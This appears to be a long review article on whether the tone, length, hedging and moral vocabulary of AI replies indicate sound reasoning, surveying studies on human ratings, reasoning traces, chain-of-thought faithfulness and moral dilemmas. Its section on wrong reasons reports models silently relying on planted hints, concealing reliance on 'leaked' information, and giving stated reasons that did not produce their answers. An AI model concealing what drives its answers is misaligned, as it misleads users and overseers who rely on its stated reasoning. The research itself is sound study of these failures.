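Participants accepted most of the wrong answers in the short and long groups. They could have caught these errors without knowing the topic, because the reasoning supported the opposite conclusion. Some did notice, including one who wrote that "the breakdown seems fine but then there is a switch at the end".

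The advantage of medium length is much less certain. The intervals overlap, and each length group contained only a few of the seven wrong answers. Friedman and colleagues also sorted existing answers by length instead of writing short and long versions of the same answer, so the medium-length errors may have been easier to spot. The longest answer had only 150 words, far fewer than many chatbot replies. The experiment shows that people often accept a wrong conclusion that sound reasoning contradicts, and it gives no sign that more text reliably prevents this.

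### Preferences for well-reasoned replies

People respond to quality as well as style. Before tuning, the evaluators in Wen's study were right more often than chance in all three setups. In Hosking's work, factual errors lowered a reply's overall score, though much less than a refusal did.

*Human Preferences for Constructive Interactions in Language Model Alignment* (Kyrychenko, Roozenbeek and colleagues, 2025) analyzed nearly 8,000 conversations in which 1,394 people from 74 countries scored replies from 21 models. A Google classifier estimated the probability that each reply showed reasoning, nuance, compassion and several other qualities. A combined measure of reasoning and nuance predicted people's scores best. Compassion raised scores only slightly, and personal stories lowered them.

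An increase from 0 to 1 on the combined measure multiplied a reply's odds of getting the highest score by 2.8. An increase of 0.1 raises the odds by about 11 percent. Kyrychenko and colleagues give 18 percent, but they divided the effect of the full increase by ten, which overstates the effect of a small increase. The preference was stronger in conversations about controversial topics, where the full increase multiplied the odds by 4.3, compared with 2.2 in conversations where users could choose any topic. It was weaker among people who thought that AI should reflect their own values.

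Preference tuning on such data should encourage good reasoning if the classifier recognizes it, but the classifier scores only the text. It counts a reply as reasoned if it makes "specific or well-reasoned points" without being disrespectful, and as nuanced if it includes several points of view. A balanced, detailed argument for a false conclusion could score highly on both. The analysis also did not adjust for length, and longer replies have more room for specific points and other perspectives. These data therefore don't show whether people preferred better reasoning or replies that looked reasoned.

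Readers can also turn against a style they recognize. Raters in Juzek and Ward's experiment compared pairs of abstracts and slightly favored those with more of the words that AI models overuse. But when those words included "nuanced", raters chose the abstract only 46.6 percent of the time, compared with 54.5 percent for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word may have stood out, as "delve" does. They noticed this pattern only after collecting the data, so it needs a separate test. If the pattern is real, readers may stop favoring a stylistic habit once they learn to associate it with AI.

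### Ratings of moral advice

Several studies have found that people rate a chatbot's moral explanations or advice at least as highly as a person's. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) showed 286 US adults ten pairs of short passages explaining why an act was or was not wrong. The acts ranged from armed robbery to eating with one's fingers. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and a student in an introductory philosophy course wrote the other. Trained raters had chosen the student passages as the best of the answers from 68 students.

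Participants did not yet know that AI had written any of the passages. For each pair, they said which writer seemed more intelligent, rational, virtuous, trustworthy and so on, or that they had no preference. The median participant chose GPT-4 as the more intelligent writer in three more pairs than they chose the student, and as the more rational writer in two more. GPT-4 also did better on fairness, virtue and trustworthiness, by smaller margins. There was no clear difference in compassion or bias.

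The researchers only partly matched the passages. They corrected the grammar, removed phrases such as "In my opinion" and limited GPT-4 to 600 characters, but its passages still averaged 405 characters, compared with 324 for the students' passages. They did not match vocabulary. On the armed robbery, the student wrote that the man "robbed a hard-working person of their money just to feed his addiction". GPT-4 cited the victim's "right to safety and personal autonomy" and "a cycle of addiction and harm". The student and GPT-4 both wrote that the robbery was wrong, and few readers would need an argument to agree.

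GPT-4's phrase about rights is also part of its argument, and Aharoni and colleagues acknowledge that style and content can be hard to separate. But we can't tell from a case this easy whether the writer would reason well about a hard one. When participants later learned that a computer had written one passage in each pair, 80 percent identified it correctly more than half the time. About 70 percent said the passages differed in word choice, and about 70 percent mentioned length.

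Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who answers readers' moral questions in The Ethicist, a column in The New York Times. People rated GPT-4o's advice above Appiah's, and also above that of a representative sample of Americans, on qualities including trustworthiness and correctness. The correctness ratings were the raters' own opinions. This account of the study comes from *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026), which notes that some of the columns may have appeared before GPT-4o's training data ended.

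Meincke and colleagues used 20 of Appiah's columns that appeared after GPT-4's release. To reduce differences in style, they gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate. The raters in their first study were 100 people recruited online, 69 business students, and 17 experts, mostly academics and some clergy. When people rated the usefulness of one piece of advice at a time, the ratings for GPT-4 and Appiah did not differ significantly. When they chose between the two, they picked GPT-4's advice 57 percent of the time. The online group picked it 59.6 percent of the time, the experts 55.5 percent and the students 51.3 percent. Only the online group's preference differed significantly from an even split.

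This is better evidence than a comparison with undergraduates, because the human writer was an expert, some of the raters were too, and the styles were more similar. But raters judged how useful the advice was, not whether its reasoning was sound, and as Meincke and colleagues acknowledge, usefulness combines the advice's substance with how well it was written. Advice can be useful because it is clear, tactful or complete, even if its argument has a gap. Nobody planted errors in the arguments to see whether the ratings would fall, as Friedman and colleagues did with logic questions. As Jacovi and Goldberg argue, human ratings also can't show whether the stated reasons are the ones that produced the advice.

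Ratings also depend on who people think wrote the text. In their second study, Meincke and colleagues randomly assigned 642 people to three groups. The first group saw only the dilemmas and chose to get advice from an AI rather than a human expert 27.4 percent of the time. The second group read the expert's and the AI's advice with the sources labelled and found the AI's more useful 46.8 percent of the time. The third group read the same advice without labels and found the AI's more useful 53.7 percent of the time.

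The last two groups read identical text, so the labels account for the difference of about seven percentage points. The larger jump from 27.4 percent is harder to interpret, because the question changed from whose advice people wanted to which advice was more useful. In four dilemmas, people who saw the AI's advice chose the AI less often than the first group, who had not seen it. In these cases, Appiah had told the reader clearly what to do, while GPT-4 had been more abstract.

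*A moral Turing test* (Garcia, Qian and Palminteri, 2026) looked at whether an answer's surface features affect whether people agree with it. The researchers collected answers to 60 scenarios from 30 people and two older models, davinci-002 and davinci-003. Another 153 people read the answers, guessed whether a person or an AI had written each one, and said whether they agreed with its verdict and its justification. They guessed correctly 64 percent of the time for the set with davinci-002 and 71 percent for the set with davinci-003.

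In both sets, length, typing errors and the use of "I" affected people's guesses about the author but had no significant effect on their agreement with the answers. People agreed less with answers they believed came from an AI. However, they were guessing the source themselves, so some may have attributed an answer to an AI because they disliked it. Meincke's study assigned labels at random, so it gives stronger evidence that the supposed source affects people's judgments.

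Garcia and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 rewrite davinci-002's answers to be shorter and to include typing errors. In dilemmas that require harming someone directly, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to save five others, people had tended to agree with the models' original answers more than with the human writers' answers. The rewritten answers had no such advantage. This is only weak evidence that polish had helped the models, because the original advantage was statistically significant only for davinci-003, whose answers the researchers did not rewrite.

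The advantage may also have had little to do with how well the models reasoned. In these dilemmas, davinci-003 endorsed sacrificing one person to save others less often than the human writers did, and readers tended to reject justifications that weighed lives against each other. The agreement score weighted the verdict and the justification equally, so a model could score well by giving the more popular verdict, even if its reasons were no better.

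## How closely wording tracks correctness

To find out whether a hedge, a long answer or a visible change of mind goes with being right, researchers use questions with known answers, because human ratings can't settle this. They measure a feature of each reply and compare the right replies with the wrong ones. Much of this work concerns reasoning models, which write out their working, called a trace, before they reply. Users can't always see the full trace, so some of these signals are available to developers but not to readers.

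Models may hedge more and reason longer on hard questions, so the best studies control for difficulty by comparing several replies to the same question.

### Confident and hedged wording

*Lexical Hints of Accuracy in LLM Reasoning Chains* (Vanhoyweghen, Verbeken and colleagues, 2025) measured the share of hedged sentences in reasoning traces by DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models solved about 70 percent of the mathematics problems in Omni-MATH, and the correlation between hedging and correctness there was −0.24 for DeepSeek and −0.14 for Claude. Both scored about 9 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder test, and the correlations were weaker, at −0.10 for DeepSeek and −0.04 for Claude. Claude's correlation on that test was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

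These associations are weak. Even the largest accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in correctness (0.24 squared). The comparison also didn't control for difficulty, and the models hedged in about 10 percent of sentences on Omni-MATH but about 20 percent on the harder test.

Words expressing doubt were more informative than words expressing confidence. "Guess", "stuck" and "hard" were among the words associated with wrong answers in every dataset. The only word consistently associated with right answers was "so", and that association was probably due to chance. When Vanhoyweghen and colleagues asked the models to state their confidence as a percentage on Humanity's Last Exam, the stated confidence differed from the actual accuracy by an average of 78 percentage points for DeepSeek and 85 for Claude.

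A particular hedge could still be useful if answers containing it were right equally often on any set of questions. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, using seven models and seven sets of questions. For each phrase, such as "fairly certain", they calculated how often the answers containing it were right. Within one set, a phrase's past accuracy predicted its later accuracy with an average error of 8 percentage points. When they used its accuracy on one set to predict its accuracy on another, the average error was 18 points. The ranking of phrases by accuracy also changed from set to set, with an average correlation of only 0.21 between two sets. A phrase's accuracy mostly rose and fell with the model's accuracy on the whole set, so the same phrase indicated a higher chance of a correct answer on easy questions than on hard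 ones.

Newer models have a similar problem. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They compared each hedge with the model's own confidence, which they estimated by asking the same question repeatedly and checking how often the new answers contradicted the first. On a scale from 0 to 1, GPT-5's average error was 0.11 within a set of questions and 0.26 between sets.

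The ranking of phrases seemed fairly stable in most of these models only when it included sentences with no hedge. When Liu and Cohan left those out, the average correlation between rankings fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3. A reader can therefore learn something about a model's confidence from whether it hedges, but not much from whether it chose "probably" or "I think". That confidence may not match the model's accuracy, since a model can give the same wrong answer every time. The models were also told to mark uncertainty. Ordinary replies may contain fewer hedges because reward models tend to penalize them.

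A cautious tone can also go with fewer errors. Hosking and colleagues asked models for replies in a cautious or an assertive tone, labelled the errors themselves, and found factual errors in 12.5 percent of the cautious replies and 24.6 percent of the assertive ones. This doesn't contradict the results on traces, because the cautious replies were also shorter and were cautious on request, whereas a model that hedges unprompted is often working on something it can't do.

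### What a direct answer means

How far a reader can trust an unhedged reply depends on how often the model declines to answer when it doesn't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge. The test's hallucination rate is how often a model guesses, instead of declining, on questions it can't answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gives 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

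Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 of 100 questions. If one guesses wrong on 59 percent of the other 40, it gives about 24 wrong answers, and 72 percent of its direct answers are right. If the other guesses wrong on only 4 percent, it gives fewer than two wrong answers, and 97 percent of its direct answers are right, though both models could use identical wording. Real models also differ in how much they know, and someone who can easily check a guess may prefer a model that makes one.

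*Beyond Accuracy* (McGee, Smith and Cabrera, 2026) provides a real example of two models with equal knowledge that guess at different rates. The study gave 15 models 73 multiple-choice questions from statistics exams. GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-nano both answered 67 percent correctly, but GPT-5 gave wrong answers to 10 percent and reached no answer on the rest, while GPT-5.4-nano gave wrong answers to 26 percent. When GPT-5 gave an answer, it was right about 88 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for GPT-5.4-nano. Some questions depended on results from an earlier question that the models couldn't see, so declining was sometimes the best possible response.

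McGee and colleagues also analyzed the vocabulary of the explanations. Accuracy ranged from 55 to 78 percent, but all 15 models used the same statistical concepts in similar proportions, and the mix did not differ between right and wrong answers. Using the right technical terms was therefore no sign of a right answer. The analysis groups words that tend to occur together, so it would miss errors such as a reversed comparison or a misread graph.

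### The length of the reasoning

The best evidence on the length of the final answer is still the experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, in which longer explanations were no more accurate. The length of the reasoning trace is more informative. *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models* (Devic, Peale and colleagues, 2025) reports how often a randomly chosen wrong answer has a longer trace than a randomly chosen right one, which would be 50 percent by chance. For OpenThinker2, a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, this happened 72.8 percent of the time on average over ten datasets, with a range from 62 to 81 percent.

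Counting a single word did almost as well, at 72.4 percent. The best word was usually "maybe". The researchers chose it separately for each dataset after seeing the results, so the figure overstates how well the method would work in practice. To check whether length only reflects difficulty, they also sorted 10,000 mathematics questions into difficulty levels that GPT-4o had helped to assign. Length still predicted errors within each level, but comparing answers to the same question is a stricter control.

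Length became a useful signal only after the models had been trained for reasoning. Devic and colleagues saw a small change of this kind when they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems. The score for length rose from 55.8 to about 59 percent, while the score for the model's stated confidence fell from 61.8 to about 56 percent. Length became more informative even though the training method removed a known bias toward long wrong answers. Training can therefore make a surface feature more informative, although rewarding polish has the opposite effect on polish.

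Other studies find weaker or less consistent links. On Omni-MATH, Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 6.2 percentage points for every 1,000 extra words in DeepSeek's traces and by 3 points for Claude's. These figures do not control for difficulty. On Humanity's Last Exam, length was not clearly related to accuracy. *Stands to Reason* (2025), which tested whether models could recognize idioms, reports that length explained at most 11 percent of the variation in correctness.

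Two studies compared traces for the same question. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* reports that shorter traces were more accurate for most of its ten models, in both mathematics and science. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) reports that length made little difference on easy questions and on the hardest ones. On questions a model could solve some of the time, accuracy was highest when a trace was about as long as the model's average correct one, or slightly shorter, and fell as traces got longer or shorter than that. A reader who sees only one trace has no way to know the right length for that question.

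### Second thoughts

Traces often contain phrases such as "wait" and "let me double-check", which look like signs of care. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to label such behavior in 15,282 traces from 15 open models. Reasoning models corrected themselves in roughly 21 to 55 percent of traces, depending on the benchmark, compared with 3 to 15 percent for comparable ordinary models. For each behavior, the researchers then subtracted the accuracy of traces without it from the accuracy of traces with it.

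In a stricter test, two versions of a small Qwen model, one trained for reasoning and one not, answered each of 250 mathematics problems eight times. The table gives the differences in percentage points for models that work with text.

| Behavior in the trace | All questions, eight models | Same question, reasoning version | Same question, ordinary version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expresses doubt | −13.9 | +0.6 | −9.4 |
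| Corrects an earlier step | +12.4 | +26.7 | +7.8 |
| Considers alternatives | +1.0 | +4.8 | +2.8 |
| Confidence fits the strength of the reasoning | +79.6 | +30.5 | +51.8 |

In the reasoning version, doubt had essentially no relationship with accuracy among responses to the same question. This suggests that doubt largely reflects how hard the question is, though the first column also covers other models and benchmarks. Self-correction was still linked to higher accuracy, and it was most useful after an error. Among traces with at least one detected error, those with a self-correction were 39 percentage points more likely to end in the right answer.

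GPT-4o could see the correct answer while it labelled the traces, so correctness may have influenced the labels behind the excellent signal in the last row. A confident trace that ends in a wrong answer is easy to call overconfident in hindsight. The same problem could affect self-correction to a lesser extent, if GPT-4o was more likely to count a change in reasoning as a correction when it led to the right answer.

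*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* measured the share of each trace that checked, restated or undid earlier work. For most models, a larger share was associated with lower accuracy on the same question, though Claude 3.7 Sonnet was an exception in mathematics. This is compatible with the previous finding, which concerned whether a trace contained any correction. One timely correction can fix an answer, while constant rechecking may mean that the model is stuck.

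The structure of a trace predicted accuracy better than these signs did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet drew each trace as a diagram of steps and marked the steps that belonged to abandoned attempts, without seeing the correct answer. In all ten models, answers were right more often when a smaller share of the steps was abandoned. Choosing the trace with the smallest share from a set of 64 raised accuracy on a set of competition problems by about 5 to 13 percentage points over choosing one at random.

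An editing experiment suggests that failed attempts also cause errors. The researchers took wrong solutions by DeepSeek R1, cut them off just after the last failed attempt, and had the model continue from there. It reached the right answer 9.7 percent of the time, compared with 23.8 percent when they deleted the failed attempt first. When a model writes "wait, that's wrong" and starts again, the rejected mistake may therefore still affect its reasoning. Models can also abandon a correct result. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) describes cases in which a model reached the right answer, kept reasoning and ended with a wrong one.

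Counting these signs has limited value because context matters. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) concludes that the position of a reflective step matters more than its presence. Models can also pick up the habit of deliberating in words through imitation. Nyandwi and colleagues examined two versions of OLMo 3 that had learned only from examples, before any preference tuning or training with verifiable rewards. The version given examples of long reasoning corrected itself in 34.5 percent of its traces, compared with 1 percent for the other.

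### Right answers with the wrong reasons

All these studies judge replies by the final answer, but a right answer can come with bad reasoning. In late 2024, Song, Chakraborty and colleagues gave five models the same school mathematics and logic problems in several formats, including true-or-false questions (*Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways*, 2025). A program checked the final answers, and people graded the reasoning.

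| Model and task | Right final answer | Fully correct reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B, mathematics, the correct answer is "true" | 98% | 57% |
| GPT-4o, logic, the correct answer is "false" | 97% | 68% |
| GPT-3.5, mathematics, the correct option is "something else" | 17% | 80% |

Gemma usually answered "true" whatever the question, so it scored well when "true" was correct and got only 10 percent right when "false" was. The models sometimes chose an answer before writing the reasoning. In the last row, GPT-3.5 usually calculated correctly but then failed to pick the option saying that the correct answer wasn't listed. The gap was much smaller in newer models' physics solutions, which Yeadon and colleagues labelled.

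Researchers often test faithfulness by planting a hint and checking whether the model mentions it. In *Unspoken Hints*, Marioriyad, Adim and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) did this with mathematical and logical problems. Correct hints raised accuracy, especially on harder problems, and incorrect hints lowered it sharply on tasks where the model was already weak, so the models were clearly using the hints.

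Whether a model acknowledged a hint depended on the hint's form and how the prompt presented it. Models often mentioned a hint written as an equation but used a bare one without mentioning it. They also acknowledged hints more when the prompt invited them to agree with the user. When the prompt presented the hint as leaked information, they became more accurate but tended to hide their reliance on it.

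*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's failure to mention a hint doesn't prove that its stated reasoning is unfaithful. A student who has glimpsed the answer key may still work through the problem, and the written steps can describe that work accurately without mentioning the key. Mentioning a hint also proves little, since a model may repeat it only to reject it.

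Any single figure for how often a model acknowledges using a hint also depends heavily on the judge. The paper's automated judge agreed with people 80 percent of the time on whether a trace acknowledged the hint's influence. But it found only 31 percent of the acknowledgements that people found, and only 36 percent of those it reported were real. With GPT-4o as the judge, 80 percent of the reported acknowledgements were real, and the paper's overall results stayed nearly the same, so its conclusions seem safe.

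Visible deliberation isn't a reliable sign of sound reasoning. Nyandwi and colleagues (2026) found that the text models they studied expressed doubt and corrected themselves more often in reasoning traces that GPT-4o labelled as worked backwards from the answer than in traces it labelled as sound. This evidence is only suggestive, because GPT-4o judged from the text alone.

### The case for style

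Lambert objects to the idea that preference tuning is "just style transfer", arguing that style is tied to the information itself. People value a good retelling of familiar history because the way a writer selects and orders facts affects what readers understand. The preference-tuned Tülu answer that Lambert prints gained an explanation of the method as well as headings and bold type.

Lambert also argues that good preference tuning raises scores on popular evaluations. This is partly circular as evidence of better reasoning, because many of those evaluations measure which replies people or automated judges prefer. Tuning can also improve one kind of quality while worsening another. Lambert quotes Alibaba's report that DPO made its early Qwen models more popular with human raters but worse on benchmarks. OLMo 3's developers faced the same choice and released a version with higher mathematics,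 coding and reasoning scores instead of the versions that chat judges liked best. Both kinds of quality can improve together, but developers have to measure them separately to know whether they have.

Complex language may be a sign of accuracy to some extent. Hosking and colleagues asked for some replies in technical language and others in words a child would understand. By their own expert labels, 18.6 percent of the technical replies and 25 percent of the simple ones contained factual errors. The technical replies also misrepresented the source material less often (10.2 compared with 16.7 percent), though they were far more repetitive. The simple replies may have been less accurate because simplifying a claim often makes it less exact. But the researchers labelled only about 60 replies of each kind, so the difference in factual errors comes down to about four replies. They also requested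 each style, so the result doesn't show that a model's more technical replies are more accurate when no style is requested.

A stronger argument for good style is that it can help readers catch errors even when it doesn't indicate whether a reply is correct. Suppose 70 of every 100 replies are right, whether their steps are clear or muddled. A reader accepts all the right ones and catches 20 of the 30 wrong ones when the steps are clear, but only 10 when they are muddled. Then 88 percent of the accepted replies are right when the steps are clear, compared with 78 percent when they are muddled. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study lacked this help when they approved faulty programs whose logic they couldn't follow.

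The benefit depends on whether the structure follows the argument. In the price question, "1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96" shows the one step that matters, but bold headings over five loosely related points give a reader nothing to check. The benefit also depends on whether readers check. Many of Friedman and colleagues' participants accepted a wrong conclusion even though the reasoning just above it supported the opposite one.

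### Mathematical proofs

The difference between convincing and correct writing is clearest in mathematics. Proofs conventionally state each step as a fact, so a flawed proof can sound as certain as a valid one. In 2025, reasoning models often wrote confident but flawed proofs. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) classified these failures and found a similar mix at four levels of difficulty. It suggests that models had mastered the methods of some fields better than others and that small errors accumulated. In the four models with public reasoning traces, longer reasoning did not indicate success and often accompanied lower accuracy.

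Two articles from December 2026 report that AI models settled famous open problems with computer-verified proofs. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* reports that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture by constructing spaces that match the ordinary four-dimensional sphere continuously but not smoothly. The main result has a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checkable proofs. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, from the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that an internal Claude model at Anthropic answered a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. A formal version of that proof also passed computer proof checkers.

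In Lean, the author writes the definitions, theorem and proof in a formal language. A small program called the kernel then accepts the proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results by fixed rules. The kernel ignores comments and checks only validity, so neither a confident explanation nor ugly, repetitive writing affects whether a proof passes. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the intended theorem, because the kernel would also accept a valid proof of a weaker claim.

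For these results, the check, not the prose, established that the argument was sound. Good prose is still useful because a mathematician may learn little about why a theorem is true from thousands of formal steps. Whether the trace faithfully describes how the model found the proof matters less here than elsewhere, because the proof's validity doesn't depend on it.

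## Whether mature moral language comes with sound moral reasoning

Moral arguments have no equivalent of a proof checker, and careful people often disagree about the right answer to a dilemma. Researchers can still test whether the reasons in a reply support its verdict, and whether the verdict stays the same when the dilemma changes only in ways that shouldn't matter.

### Moral performance and moral competence

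Haas, Bridgers and colleagues (2026) distinguish moral performance from moral competence in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, a paper in Nature. Performance means giving morally appropriate answers, and competence means giving them because of morally relevant considerations. Co-author Joshua May, a philosopher, told the university news site UAB Reporter (2026) that it is possible to perform well without understanding.

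Competence is similar to faithfulness, but a model can be competent without being faithful. Suppose a model advises a parent not to read their teenage daughter's diary because she would stop trusting them, but its reply mentions only her dignity. The model was competent in this case because lost trust is a relevant consideration, but its reply was unfaithful because the stated reason did not produce the advice.

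Ratings of moral answers, such as those Garcia and colleagues collected, measure only performance, since readers might agree just as readily with an answer copied from a textbook.

A model can imitate moral reasoning without doing any, which Haas and colleagues call the facsimile problem. Training data includes the standard dilemmas and decades of commentary on them, so a model's good answer to a standard dilemma may come from memory. That doesn't make the answer worse, but it is then weak evidence of how the model will handle a case that nobody has written about. UAB Reporter gives allocating organs for transplant as an example of a decision where this would matter.

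The roadmap proposes several remedies. One is to write cases that models can't have seen, such as a puzzle in which artificial insemination makes a father his own half-brother. Another is to repeat each case in different words and formats, because models have given opposite answers to the same question depending on whether it was multiple choice or asked for a brief reply in their own words.

Researchers should also vary the details of a case, both relevant and irrelevant ones. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but usually not when the lie protects a surprise party. Whether the lie comes on a Monday or a Tuesday makes no difference. A competent model should change its answer when the surprise party is added and keep it when only the day changes. A model that condemned every lie would be right about the day but wrong about the party, so a good test needs both kinds of change.

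May does not believe that current models are morally competent. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues nearly the opposite, that they are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person. It suggests that the best way to see this is to put a favorite dilemma to a good model. But such a conversation tests performance, and the facsimile problem is that a model that only imitates moral reasoning can give the same replies as one that actually reasons.

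### Thirteen models and Kohlberg's stages

Kasat and colleagues asked whether models reason morally or only sound as if they do. They gave 13 tuned models six well-known dilemmas, including the trolley problem and the case of Heinz, who can't afford the drug his dying wife needs and must decide whether to steal it. They posed each dilemma three ways: directly, with an instruction to reason step by step, and with an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher. Other language models then assigned each of the more than 600 replies to a stage in the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory of moral development.

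Kohlberg's six stages describe how people justify moral decisions. People appeal to punishment and self-interest at the first two stages, to social expectations and rules at the next two, and to abstract principles at the last two. The table illustrates the stages with invented reasons for stealing the drug and gives Kasat and colleagues' figures for models and people.

| Stage | A reason for stealing the drug | Models' replies | People (approximate) |
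|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | He'll be in trouble if he lets her die. | 0% | 5% |
| 2 | He needs her, and the druggist won't lose much. | 1% | 10% |
| 3 | A good husband would do it. | 3% | 15% |
| 4 | He vowed to care for her, though he must accept the legal penalty. | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | Property laws exist to serve people, so they should give way to a life. | 55% | 15% |
| 6 | Every human life has a worth that no property right can outweigh. | 31% | 5% |

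The top two stages account for 86 percent of the models' replies but only about 20 percent of people's. Every model averaged stage 5 or higher, including one with only 8 billion parameters. Kasat and colleagues call this moral ventriloquism, meaning that models acquire the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning through tuning, without the development that normally lies behind it. They present the models' use of this language as a finding, but the lack of reasoning behind it only as a hypothesis.

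The figures are less precise than they look. Another breakdown in the paper shows Stage 4 replies from only two models, at about 11 percent of their replies, and almost no replies below that stage. That would put about 98 percent of all replies at the top two stages. Kasat and colleagues base the human figures on the wider literature on moral development and on the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people chose whom a driverless car should spare. Those choices don't reveal a person's stage, because a stage describes the reasons behind a choice. Still, no plausible correction would make the models' language resemble that of most adults.

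### From moral language to moral reasoning

A reply might score at a high stage only because it contains certain words. Tuning tends to reward talk of rights and universal principles, and Kohlberg's highest stages consist of such talk. Kasat and colleagues acknowledge that this could make their interpretation circular. They also found that, for nearly all the models, every Stage 6 reply contained words they treat as characteristic of that stage, which adds to the worry.

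Versions of GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 scored the replies, and the average stages they assigned were close, between 5.35 and 5.47. But similar averages don't show that the judges agreed on individual replies, and three tuned models could share a bias toward moral vocabulary. The study has no human scores for comparison. If the judges were responding to vocabulary, the result still shows that models use mature moral language, but not whether the models' reasoning is sound.

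Kasat and colleagues also infer that the models don't reason, because they don't develop as people do. They expect a model that reasons to move up the stages as it gets larger and to settle around Stage 4, as most adults do. But a language model learns from text that adults wrote, including philosophers, so we shouldn't expect it to repeat a child's progress. A moral philosopher would probably also score 5 or 6 on all six dilemmas, and few people would call the philosopher's answers empty rhetoric.

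Showing that the moral rhetoric came from tuning would require a comparison with base models, and the study included none. As a partial control, Kasat and colleagues point to Qwen3-30B Coder, a model tuned for programming, which they say received less moral tuning and had a lower average stage. It did use a sparser moral vocabulary, but its average stage was 5.33, the same as DeepSeek R1's and higher than that of six other models, including GPT-4o (5.22) and the general-purpose Qwen3-32B (5.00). Across all models, the type of tuning had no statistically significant effect on the stage. The high stages could therefore come from tuning, pretraining or both.

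The models' average stage varied little between dilemmas, from 5.28 for a case of stolen food to 5.61 for the trolley problem. Kasat and colleagues conclude from this that the models were not reasoning about the particular problem. But two replies at the same stage can contain quite different arguments. For example, a judge who decides a theft case and a libel case from constitutional principles would be at the same stage both times.

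The models also made different choices in different dilemmas. Nearly all their replies favored breaking a rule in the trolley, stolen food and promise cases, and nearly all favored following a rule in a case about a doctor telling the truth. The replies were split on the other two cases.

The statistic behind the claim of rigidity is also doubtful. Kasat and colleagues report a consistency coefficient above 0.90 for every model, but a graph in their paper shows a notably low value for DeepSeek V3.1. The calculation described in their appendix treats the models as subjects and the dilemmas as raters. A high value would then mean that the models rank in much the same order on each dilemma, which wouldn't show whether any one model reasons the same way across dilemmas.

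A more direct sign of bad reasoning would be a reply whose reasons don't support its choice. Kasat and colleagues report this mismatch, which they call moral decoupling, in some models, most clearly in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B. Overall, however, the stage of the reasons was associated with the choice of action, with a Cramér's V of 0.61 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (a perfect one).

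The mismatches are hard to interpret because the study expects Stage 5 and 6 reasons to accompany rule-breaking, which Kohlberg's stages don't require. Someone could argue on principle against stealing the drug, because every patient has an equal claim to it and theft would favor a patient whose husband was willing to steal. To find real incoherence, a reader would have to check whether each argument supports its conclusion. Kasat and colleagues suggest a better test for future work, using dilemmas in which the more prestigious moral language supports the wrong action.

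### Answers that change for no good reason

Researchers can find some faults in moral reasoning without deciding which moral theory is right. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compares models' answers to dilemmas with people's. The models showed a stronger omission bias than people did, meaning they preferred doing nothing over acting. Most of them were also biased toward answering "no", which could reverse their advice when the question was reworded.

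Asking both whether to act and whether to refrain distinguishes an omission bias from a bias toward answering "no". Suppose a user has seen a colleague pad an expense claim. A model with an omission bias answers "no" to "Should I report it?" and "yes" to "Should I keep quiet?", so it advises keeping quiet both times. A model with a bias toward "no" answers "no" to both questions, so its two recommendations contradict each other.

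Many people think it is worse to cause a harm than to allow one, so the omission bias isn't clearly a mistake, but reversing an answer because the question was rephrased is a mistake on any moral theory. The reversal also bears on whether the model's stated reasons are the ones that produced its answer. If the model defends one answer by appealing to fairness and the other by appealing to loyalty, both arguments leave out the phrasing, which made the difference. Someone who saw only one of the arguments might take it seriously.

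Unlike Kasat and colleagues, Cheung and colleagues also compared models with and without fine-tuning for chat. They concluded that the biases probably come from that fine-tuning. Chat tuning usually includes example conversations as well as preference judgments, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of preference tuning. It does suggest that the tuning that makes a model sound like a careful adviser can make some of its advice less consistent.

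*Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (Zhu and Lazar, 2026) cites experiments by Shaw and colleagues in which irrelevant emotional context shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30 percent, even in scenarios with little moral ambiguity.

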